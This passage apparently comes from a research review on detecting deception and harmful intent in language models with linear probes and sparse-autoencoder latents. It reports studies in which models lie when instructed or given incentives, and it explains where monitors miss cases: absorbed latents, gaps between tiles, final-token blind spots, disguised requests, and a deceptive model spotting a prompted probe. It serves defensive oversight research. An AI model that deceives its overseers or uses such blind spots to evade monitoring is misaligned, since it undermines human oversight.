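The three settings may not share a single subspace, either. When the researchers chose components using all the labels, only five were chosen for more than one setting, compared with an average of three or four for random sets of the same sizes. The two insider-trading settings shared none, although they belong to the same story. The selection method may have chosen among nearly interchangeable components, so the low overlap does not prove that the settings use separate signals. But the evidence is stronger for a subspace that role-play shares with each setting than for one that all of them share.

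Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a small subspace by having Llama 3.2-3B answer questions as deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and as honest ones, such as a whistleblower. A single direction separated the two groups, and the model's default assistant persona was close to the honest group. Probes limited to the three main directions of variation among these characters transferred better between most pairs of deception datasets than probes on the full activations. They sometimes did worse than the full-activation probes on the dataset they were trained on, as we would expect if the missing directions contained cues specific to that dataset.

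In all these training sets, the model is instructed to deceive or to play a part. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with deception the model chose when a scenario gave it an incentive. The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with about 0.01 for random directions. Each setting had its own honest answers, so the overlap does not come from a shared comparison set, as some of the similarity among the 55 harm probes may have. In the hierarchy view, the directions for two child concepts have a cosine of 0.5 when the part they inherit from their parent is as long as the part unique to each.

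A probe trained on spontaneous deception detected instructed deception almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse: those trained on instructed answers correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

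Steering could both increase and decrease omission, which is evidence that the shared part influences the model's behavior. Adding the direction for instructed omission raised the average omission score on spontaneous prompts from 50 to 76 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the score to 17. The best steering directions came from the last token of the prompt, even though a probe could barely detect spontaneous deception there (AUROC 0.604) and did better elsewhere.

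### One direction or many?

The strongest case for a common direction comes from Nyoma (2026). *Rift* tests whether a deception probe for one model works on another. Activations from two models can't be compared directly, because their numbers have different meanings and one model may have more of them. Nyoma therefore gave every model the same 48 neutral prompts and described each activation by its cosine similarity to the activation for each prompt. This gives 48 numbers that can be compared across models.

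The models were Qwen2.5-1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B. Probes trained on one model and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.933. The average was still 0.821 when training and testing also used different ways of eliciting lies, with a role-play instruction in one and a bluffing game in the other.

These results suggest that different models organize instructed lying in similar ways, but the lies were simple and the models small. Both methods of prompting the lies also present them as a game or fiction, so the probe may partly detect that framing. When Nyoma padded the honest prompts to match the length of the deceptive ones, transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 remained at 0.87 to 0.90, but transfer to or from Phi-3 fell sharply or reversed, in one case dropping from 0.96 to nearly 0. The padding may have disturbed Phi-3, so this result is hard to interpret. In Qwen, adding the deception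 direction produced incoherent text instead of plausible lies, and subtracting it never restored truthful answers.

Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, argue that models represent deception along many directions. They had models argue for right and wrong answers to factual questions and trained a probe to tell the arguments apart. They then removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. They counted about 20 directions in Qwen 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 14B and a 7B DeepSeek model.

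This method can find many directions even when there is only one feature. Suppose that honest and deceptive activations differ only along a single arrow. As with the harm probes, removing the direction of an imperfect probe leaves part of the arrow behind. If every probe is at an angle θ to what remains of the arrow, the fraction of its length left after n rounds is

(sin θ)ⁿ

At an angle of 75 degrees, half the arrow is left after 20 rounds and 3% after 100. The count then depends on probe quality and noise as well as on how the model represents deception. The method also counts every cue that correlates with the label. Arguments for wrong answers may be vaguer, longer or more forceful than arguments for right ones, and each difference could add a direction to the count.

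All the directions Boxo and colleagues found also came from one kind of deception, so even an accurate count would not show that different kinds have different directions. They acknowledge that asking a model to argue for a wrong answer may not capture true deception. The selective removal by Ying and colleagues is better evidence for multiple directions, because they removed all the linearly readable information about one kind of truth at once and then tested the others.

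The results fit a hierarchy with a modest shared component better than they fit a single direction or a set of unrelated ones. Within one setting, a weighted sum is usually enough, which fits the sum view. As with harm, the labels are yes-or-no, so the manifold and region views remain mostly untested. Some kinds of deception may have no shared representation. Smith and colleagues expect reflex-like deception to rely on separate mechanisms. Their extreme example is a model that looks up every answer in a huge table, where some entries are lies but nothing marks them as lies.

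### Latents labelled "deception"

Some dictionary latents already have labels such as "deception", but an active latent of this kind may not mean that the model is deceiving anyone. Templeton and colleagues, who found latents related to deception in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, cautioned that a model can represent lying without being deceptive itself. For example, a latent that is active on stories about betrayal might represent only the topic.

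In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether such latents are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one team and can win by claiming to belong to the other. All 38 models they tested lied at least once. In a public dictionary for Google's Gemma, latents with automatic labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active.

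The researchers also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 latents whose labels related to deception. The model kept lying about its team whether they turned the latents up or down. Suppressing a latent for bananas with the same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas. A false claim such as "I am a Snail" contains no words about deception, so there is no reason to expect a latent for that topic to activate on it.

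These results are preliminary and come from a small number of trials, and a party game is close to role-play. They are stronger evidence against the labels than against the dictionaries. DeLeeuw and colleagues found that unlabelled latents could separate responses that went ahead with insider trading from refusals. However, the latents that differed most included ones for financial transactions and market regulation, and the comparison was about making the trade rather than hiding it.

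Moustafa and colleagues compared probes on a dictionary's 131,072 latents with probes on the original activations of Gemma-2-27B. The two kinds of probe scored almost the same when they were trained and tested within the same setting, using a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. Both had an AUROC of 0.92 in a game where the model has to convince the user of something false. For false denials of hazardous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.76 with latents and 0.79 with activations. The dictionary therefore kept most of the information a probe needs, even if no single latent with a suitable label contains it.

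## What each view implies for monitoring

If no latent labelled "deception" reliably activates when a model deceives someone, the developer has to build the monitor from something else. The four views imply different ways to do this and predict different mistakes. The developer can test for each of these mistakes without knowing which view is right.

### Monitoring a weighted sum

If deception is a sum of features, the alarm should compute one weighted sum and sound when it passes a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the weights are 2 for "false statement", 1 for "concealment" and −2 for "fiction", and that the threshold is 1.5:

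| Conversation | False statement | Concealment | Fiction | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A false progress report | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | Correct alarm |
| A chapter of a novel | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Correct silence |
| A lie to a novelist about book sales | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Missed |
| An honest list of common myths | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | False alarm |

Both mistakes happen because a sum lets one feature cancel another or make up for its absence. The "fiction" latent cancels the signal from the lie about book sales, and a high "false statement" activation triggers the alarm even though nobody is concealing anything.

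A weight can also reflect an accident of the training data. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) describes a way to check for this. Fomin used latents to train a detector of malicious prompts on 18 datasets, then retrained it with each dataset left out in turn. A latent's retention is the smallest ratio of its new weight to its original one. If a latent has a weight of 2 with all the data but 0.2 without one dataset, its retention is at most 0.1, so it is useful mainly because of that dataset.

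Of the 50 latents with the largest weights, 28% had a retention below 0.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, as did 44% in Gemma-3-27B. Removing the low-retention latents from the Llama detector hardly changed its performance because other latents took their place. Measuring retention can expose a suspicious cue, but removing that cue may not fix the detector.

### Monitoring a hierarchy

If deception is a parent concept, the alarm should read the parent and its children together. Absorption, in which a child's latent takes over the parent's role, can otherwise hide a whole kind of deception. Suppose a test set has 1,000 deceptive conversations, and a latent for false reports of finished work has absorbed the general "deception" latent:

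| Kind of deception | Conversations | Parent latent active | Parent or child latent active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Flattery | 250 | 250 | 250 |
| False reports of finished work | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

The parent latent misses the 15% of cases that are false reports. It doesn't activate on them at all, so lowering the threshold can't recover them. The usual summary score, AUROC, barely reflects the problem. It is still about 0.92 if the latent is active on 1% of honest conversations, always more weakly than on the 850 cases it detects. If the model then starts working as an agent and 60% of its deception is false reports, the same alarm will catch only 40% of cases.

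Adding the child latent catches the missed cases but may cause false alarms, because such latents often respond to inputs outside the parent category, as they did with word beginnings. The "false report" latent, for example, might also respond to truthful reports of finished work.

A safer method is to measure the total contribution of all active latents along the parent's direction. If that direction is (1, 0) and the absorbing atom is (0.71, 0.71) with a strength of 1.41, the contribution is 1.41 × 0.71, or about 1, which is the full amount of the parent. A linear probe along the parent's direction gives the same reading without a dictionary.

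*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar hidden gap. One latent in Gemma-2-9B detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99. On a French translation of the text, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the latent was inactive on the French phrase. Another latent may respond to it, but someone who tested only English would have no reason to look for one. To validate a hierarchical alarm, the developer should measure the share of cases it catches for each kind of deception separately, and test it on kinds that were absent from training.

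### Monitoring a curved surface

If deception varies by degree along a curve, the alarm should use a group of latents to estimate the activation's position on it. For example, a scale could run from 0 for an accurate report to 10 for a complete invention, with four latents that peak at 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each latent has a strength of 1 at its peak and falls steadily to 0 two points away.

An alarm that goes off only when at least one latent reaches 0.6 misses reports near the midpoint between two tiles. For example, a report at 3 gives the two nearest latents a strength of 0.5 each, so the alarm doesn't go off. The alarm misses everything between 2.8 and 3.2, between 4.8 and 5.2, and between 6.8 and 7.2. Together, these gaps make up a fifth of the range from 2 to 8.

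The four strengths add up to 1 everywhere in that range, so a threshold on their total has no gaps. The average of the features' positions, weighted by these strengths, also gives the report's position. A report at 2.6 produces a strength of 0.7 in the feature at 2 and 0.3 in the feature at 4, and 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.6. The developer can then decide how far along the scale a report must be to trigger the alarm.

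The position means little when the group is hardly active. Strengths of 0.01 at both 6 and 8 would give a position of 7 for a text unrelated to deception, so the alarm should check the total strength first. False alarms could also come from latents that belong to several curves. For example, a latent for "ends in 7" might respond to prices as well as years.

The developer needs to test examples at many points along the scale from accurate reports to complete inventions, and check whether the alarm rate dips partway. Testing only the two ends would not reveal the gaps.

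### Monitoring a region

If deception is a bounded region, a monitor should measure how close an activation is to typical cases of deception. Suppose a typical deceptive activation is (3, 1) and a typical honest one is (1, 3). A linear probe along the difference between them, (2, −2), gives the typical deceptive activation a score of 4. It gives (6, 2) a score of 8, although that activation is about 3.2 units from the typical deceptive one and may not resemble any real deception.

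*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) compares several probes, including one that uses a score based on closeness. The score is the cosine between the activation and the average positive example, minus the cosine between the activation and the average negative example. Both (3, 1) and (6, 2) score 0.4, because a cosine depends only on direction. The score therefore cannot grow without limit, but it still does not reject (6, 2).

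Assigning (6, 2) to the nearer of the two typical cases does not reject it either, even though it is 5.1 units from the honest case. A region also needs a maximum distance from its typical case. Activations beyond that distance could go to a reviewer as unfamiliar, since there is no basis for labeling them honest.

An alarm of this type will miss deception that is far from the known cases. It will also raise false alarms for honest answers that resemble typical lies, such as a careful refusal to reveal a password. Averaging several separate kinds of deception into one center can cause both mistakes, because the average may fall between them, among honest answers.

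In Fomin's tests, a detector based on distance was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than a linear probe on unfamiliar datasets. This is evidence against relying on distance alone, though the tests covered only one simple version of such a detector. To validate a region alarm, the developer should include both typical and unusual cases and check how the alarm behaves between and beyond them.

| View | What the alarm reads | Likely misses | Likely false alarms | Validation |
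|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | One weighted sum with a threshold | Cases where a feature with a negative weight cancels the others | A large amount of one ingredient, or an accidental cue | Leave out whole datasets and see which weights survive |
| Hierarchy | The parent and its children, or the total along the parent's direction | Kinds whose latents have absorbed the parent | Child latents that respond outside the category | Measure each kind separately and hold some out |
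| Curved surfaces | The total strength of a group of latents and the position on the surface | Values between tiles | Latents shared with other properties, and positions computed from very weak activity | Test many degrees, including mild ones |
| Regions | Distance from typical cases, with a maximum | Unfamiliar kinds and unusual cases | Honest cases that resemble typical lies | Test unusual cases and points between and beyond the known ones |

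### Dictionaries against dense probes

Most of these alarms could use either a dictionary's latents or the whole activation as input. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), an early comparison by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic, was fairly favorable to latents. They trained classifiers to recognize harmful prompts about biological weapons. Latents did slightly better than activations on computer-generated test prompts and slightly worse on prompts written by people. On prompts translated into other languages or encodings, the AUROC was 0.96 with latents and 0.90 with activations. The team described the work as preliminary, and had trained its dictionaries on extra biology text.

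Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test with 113 classification tasks. For each task, they used validation data to pick the best of five standard methods, then repeated the choice with SAE probes as an extra option. They picked an SAE probe for 14 tasks, and average performance on new data fell slightly. SAE probes did not help on average when examples were scarce, when positive cases were rare or when some labels were wrong. They also often generalized worse when the test data differed from the training data.

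The two studies disagree partly because of how they combined tokens. When every method used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of tasks. Taking each latent's largest value across all the tokens raised this share to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could also use all the tokens, so some of the latents' apparent advantage had come from comparing them with probes limited to the last token.

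Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI, in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, found a larger role for dictionaries. They studied a version of GPT-4o on four tasks, which included detecting violence and false answers. One of their methods, prompted probing, adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" to the text and trains a probe on the activation at the end. Their advice depends on the developer's resources:

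- **Plenty of computing power while the model runs:** ask the model directly, or use prompted probing if there are labelled examples.
- **Many labelled examples and enough computing power to train a dictionary in advance:** use a probe on latents.
- **Little computing power at either stage:** use an ordinary probe.

Prompted probing needed the fewest examples and generalized well, while SAE probes generalized worse than ordinary probes in two of four tests. But prompted probing asks the model a question, and Tillman and Mossing warn that a deceptive model could recognize the question and hide its deception. A probe that only reads activations the model has already computed does not alert the model in this way.

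Fomin's test is closer to the conditions a deployed alarm would work in. In ordinary cross-validation, which trains and tests on different examples from the same datasets, a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. This fell to 0.912 when each dataset was tested with a probe trained only on the others, and a probe on latents scored 0.838. On Gemma-3-27B, latents did better than activations, with 76.2% accuracy compared with 68.3%. The 2026 result therefore supports dense probes in one model but doesn't establish a general rule.

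The fall from 0.996 may have occurred because a probe can score very well on the original data by detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, and a classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the latents 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried removing the directions that identified the datasets, but accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell by 1.75 points, which suggests that those directions also carry some information about malice.

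*Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman, 2026) reports that latents were worse than activations for detecting jailbreaks in all four models tested, by 0.05 to 0.39 AUROC. Rahman attributes this to dictionaries dropping directions along which activations vary little, even when those directions separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. The result agrees with DeepMind's harmful-intent study, where reconstructed activations also did worse on unfamiliar data.

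Rahman proposes using a dense probe to detect harmful prompts and latents to explain why the probe flagged them. For 98% of harmful prompts, at least one of the ten strongest latents had a label related to safety. That percentage is hard to interpret without the same percentage for harmless prompts, and the labels may be wrong.

### Where dictionaries do help

In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) used latents to change a model's behavior instead of detecting a concept. They compared harmful requests alone with the same requests inside text designed to get past the model's safeguards, identified the latents that changed, and steered the model to reverse the change. In all four models they tested, this gave a better balance between safety and general ability than steering with a difference of average activations. The advantage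 was largest for attack types absent from training.

The decoder only adds up atoms, so changing a fixed set of latents by fixed amounts is the same as adding one fixed vector to the activation. The dictionary helped the researchers choose a better direction, and the model could then run without the dictionary. This fits the sum view well. It is also consistent with the poor detection results, because a dictionary can contain enough good atoms to build a useful direction and still lose information that a detector needs.

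Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) propose a broader explanation in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, which shares three authors with the theory of atomic features. They argue that dictionaries are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Someone with labelled examples of a concept can train a probe on the full activation, which contains at least as much information as the reconstruction. A dictionary is more useful for an open question, such as which concepts predict clicks on a headline, because it supplies a list of candidates.

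The argument about information is not conclusive, because a probe trained on limited data may do better with a more convenient description, even if that description contains less information. Still, the distinction accounts for much of the evidence. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for academic formatting instructions that their classifier used as evidence of harmlessness. Classifiers trained on plain activations depended on the same cue, which nobody had thought to look for. However, Kantamneni and colleagues first used latents to discover that one dataset's computer-written texts tended to end in a period, then found that an ordinary probe could reveal this too.

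Goodfire, which has used SAE probes to find personal data at Rakuten, argues that benchmarks with clean labels and familiar data may understate how well dictionaries work. Fomin's Gemma result partly supports this, but the Llama result and most of the tests on shifted data are evidence against it. For deception, the developer has good reason to start with a dense probe and use a dictionary to investigate what the probe responds to.

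### Which tokens to read

A monitor can fail even when it looks for the right shape, because the evidence may be at a token it does not read. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, used three models to study probes that read only the final token of a prompt. The probes detected about 95% of plain harmful requests, but only 64% to 87% of the same requests when other text disguised them. They also flagged 23% to 36% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous.

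Making the probes more complex did not reliably help. Doda then applied the same probes to earlier tokens. In all 279 missed prompts where the original request could be located, the probe detected it at the request itself. The model had represented the harmful content, but the probe could no longer detect it by the final token.

Using the highest score from any token flagged every disguised request, but also every harmless test prompt. Doda also tried a statistical model of how activations change over the course of a prompt, which caught about 90% to 95% of the missed requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the harmless prompts. Doda presents this as a way to diagnose the problem, not as a finished defense.

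Averaging scores over tokens can hide a few high scores in a long prompt. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, of which ten score 5 and the rest score −0.1. The average is about −0.05, so an alarm with a threshold of zero would not trigger. An alarm based on the highest score would catch this prompt, but it would give more false alarms on longer prompts. If each harmless token independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a score high enough to trigger the alarm, about 10% of harmless prompts with 1,000 tokens would trigger it, and almost all of those with 100,000 tokens would.

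Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe a compromise in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their preferred probe computes a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3% of harmful requests in very long prompts, while a linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99%. The better probe also passed each activation through a small neural network first, so the way it combined tokens may not explain the whole improvement.

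### Probes in deployed systems

Kramár and colleagues designed their probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed request, because almost all users are harmless. Their preferred probe had a weighted error of 2.6%. Having Gemini 2.5 Flash judge each request reduced this to 2.0%, but cost more than 10,000 times as much.

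Combining the probe with Gemini gave a lower error than using either alone, although the uncertainty in these estimates is large. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Gemini. The probe still missed 42% of harmful requests that another model had rewritten to look innocent. According to Kramár and colleagues, this work informed the probes that Google now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.

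Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a linear probe checks every exchange for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from all the model's layers, which worked better than reading only some. Suspicious exchanges go to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the final score combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

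In December 2025, Anthropic tested the system on real traffic in a shadow deployment. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic on to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to defeat the system and found one serious weakness, but no single method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes, which helps explain why they worked better together.

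OpenAI also screens some traffic in two stages. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI's first stage as a fast classifier that checks whether the topic is biology, whereas Anthropic's probe is meant to detect harmful exchanges from the start.

Other researchers are working on how to run probes in practice. *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software that runs probes while a model serves many users at once. Some of these probes can stop an answer partway through. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes and found that small numerical differences between computing setups do not harm probes that read a fixed prompt.

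The probes at Google and Anthropic are meant to detect misuse by users. Evidence of misuse is usually in the text, and experts can label examples. A deception alarm has to classify the model's own conduct, and probes for one kind of deception often fail on another. These deployments therefore show that probes are practical, but not that they can detect deception.

### What holds under every view

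Whatever shape a concept has inside a model, a developer needs to know what fraction of a monitor's flags would be correct at realistic rates of deception. Suppose 100 of a million conversations are deceptive, and a monitor flags 95% of them, along with 1% of honest conversations. It flags 95 deceptive conversations and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.05% without missing more deceptive conversations would raise this to about one in six. If a monitor takes little compute, the conversations it flags therefore need a second, more careful check.

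Real examples of deception will probably be scarce too. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes with only one to ten positive examples. On MASK, using hundreds of honest examples, rather than only as many as there were dishonest ones, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.055. On a spam task, adding positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Adding too many of these made the probes worse, perhaps because the probes learned the language model's style.

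An accurate alarm may also be detecting something that tends to occur alongside deception, rather than deception itself. A nervous tone might accompany most of a model's lies, for example, but an alarm based on tone would fail if the model learned to lie calmly. Under all four views, alarms therefore need testing on new sources and new kinds of deception.

Other decisions depend on the view. On the sum view, a higher score is stronger evidence of deception, so reviewers should start with the highest scores. On the region view, an extremely high score may mean the activation is unlike any known case. If all kinds of deception share a parent concept, a good probe for the parent's component should catch a new kind, but an alarm that goes off only near known cases probably would not. A developer who believes deception comes in degrees also needs mild examples, which would be unnecessary if it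 had only a few separate forms.

The developer does not have to choose one view, because reading activations takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. The developer could run a weighted sum, a check on each known kind, a group of latents and a distance measure side by side, and send a reviewer the conversations on which these methods disagree.
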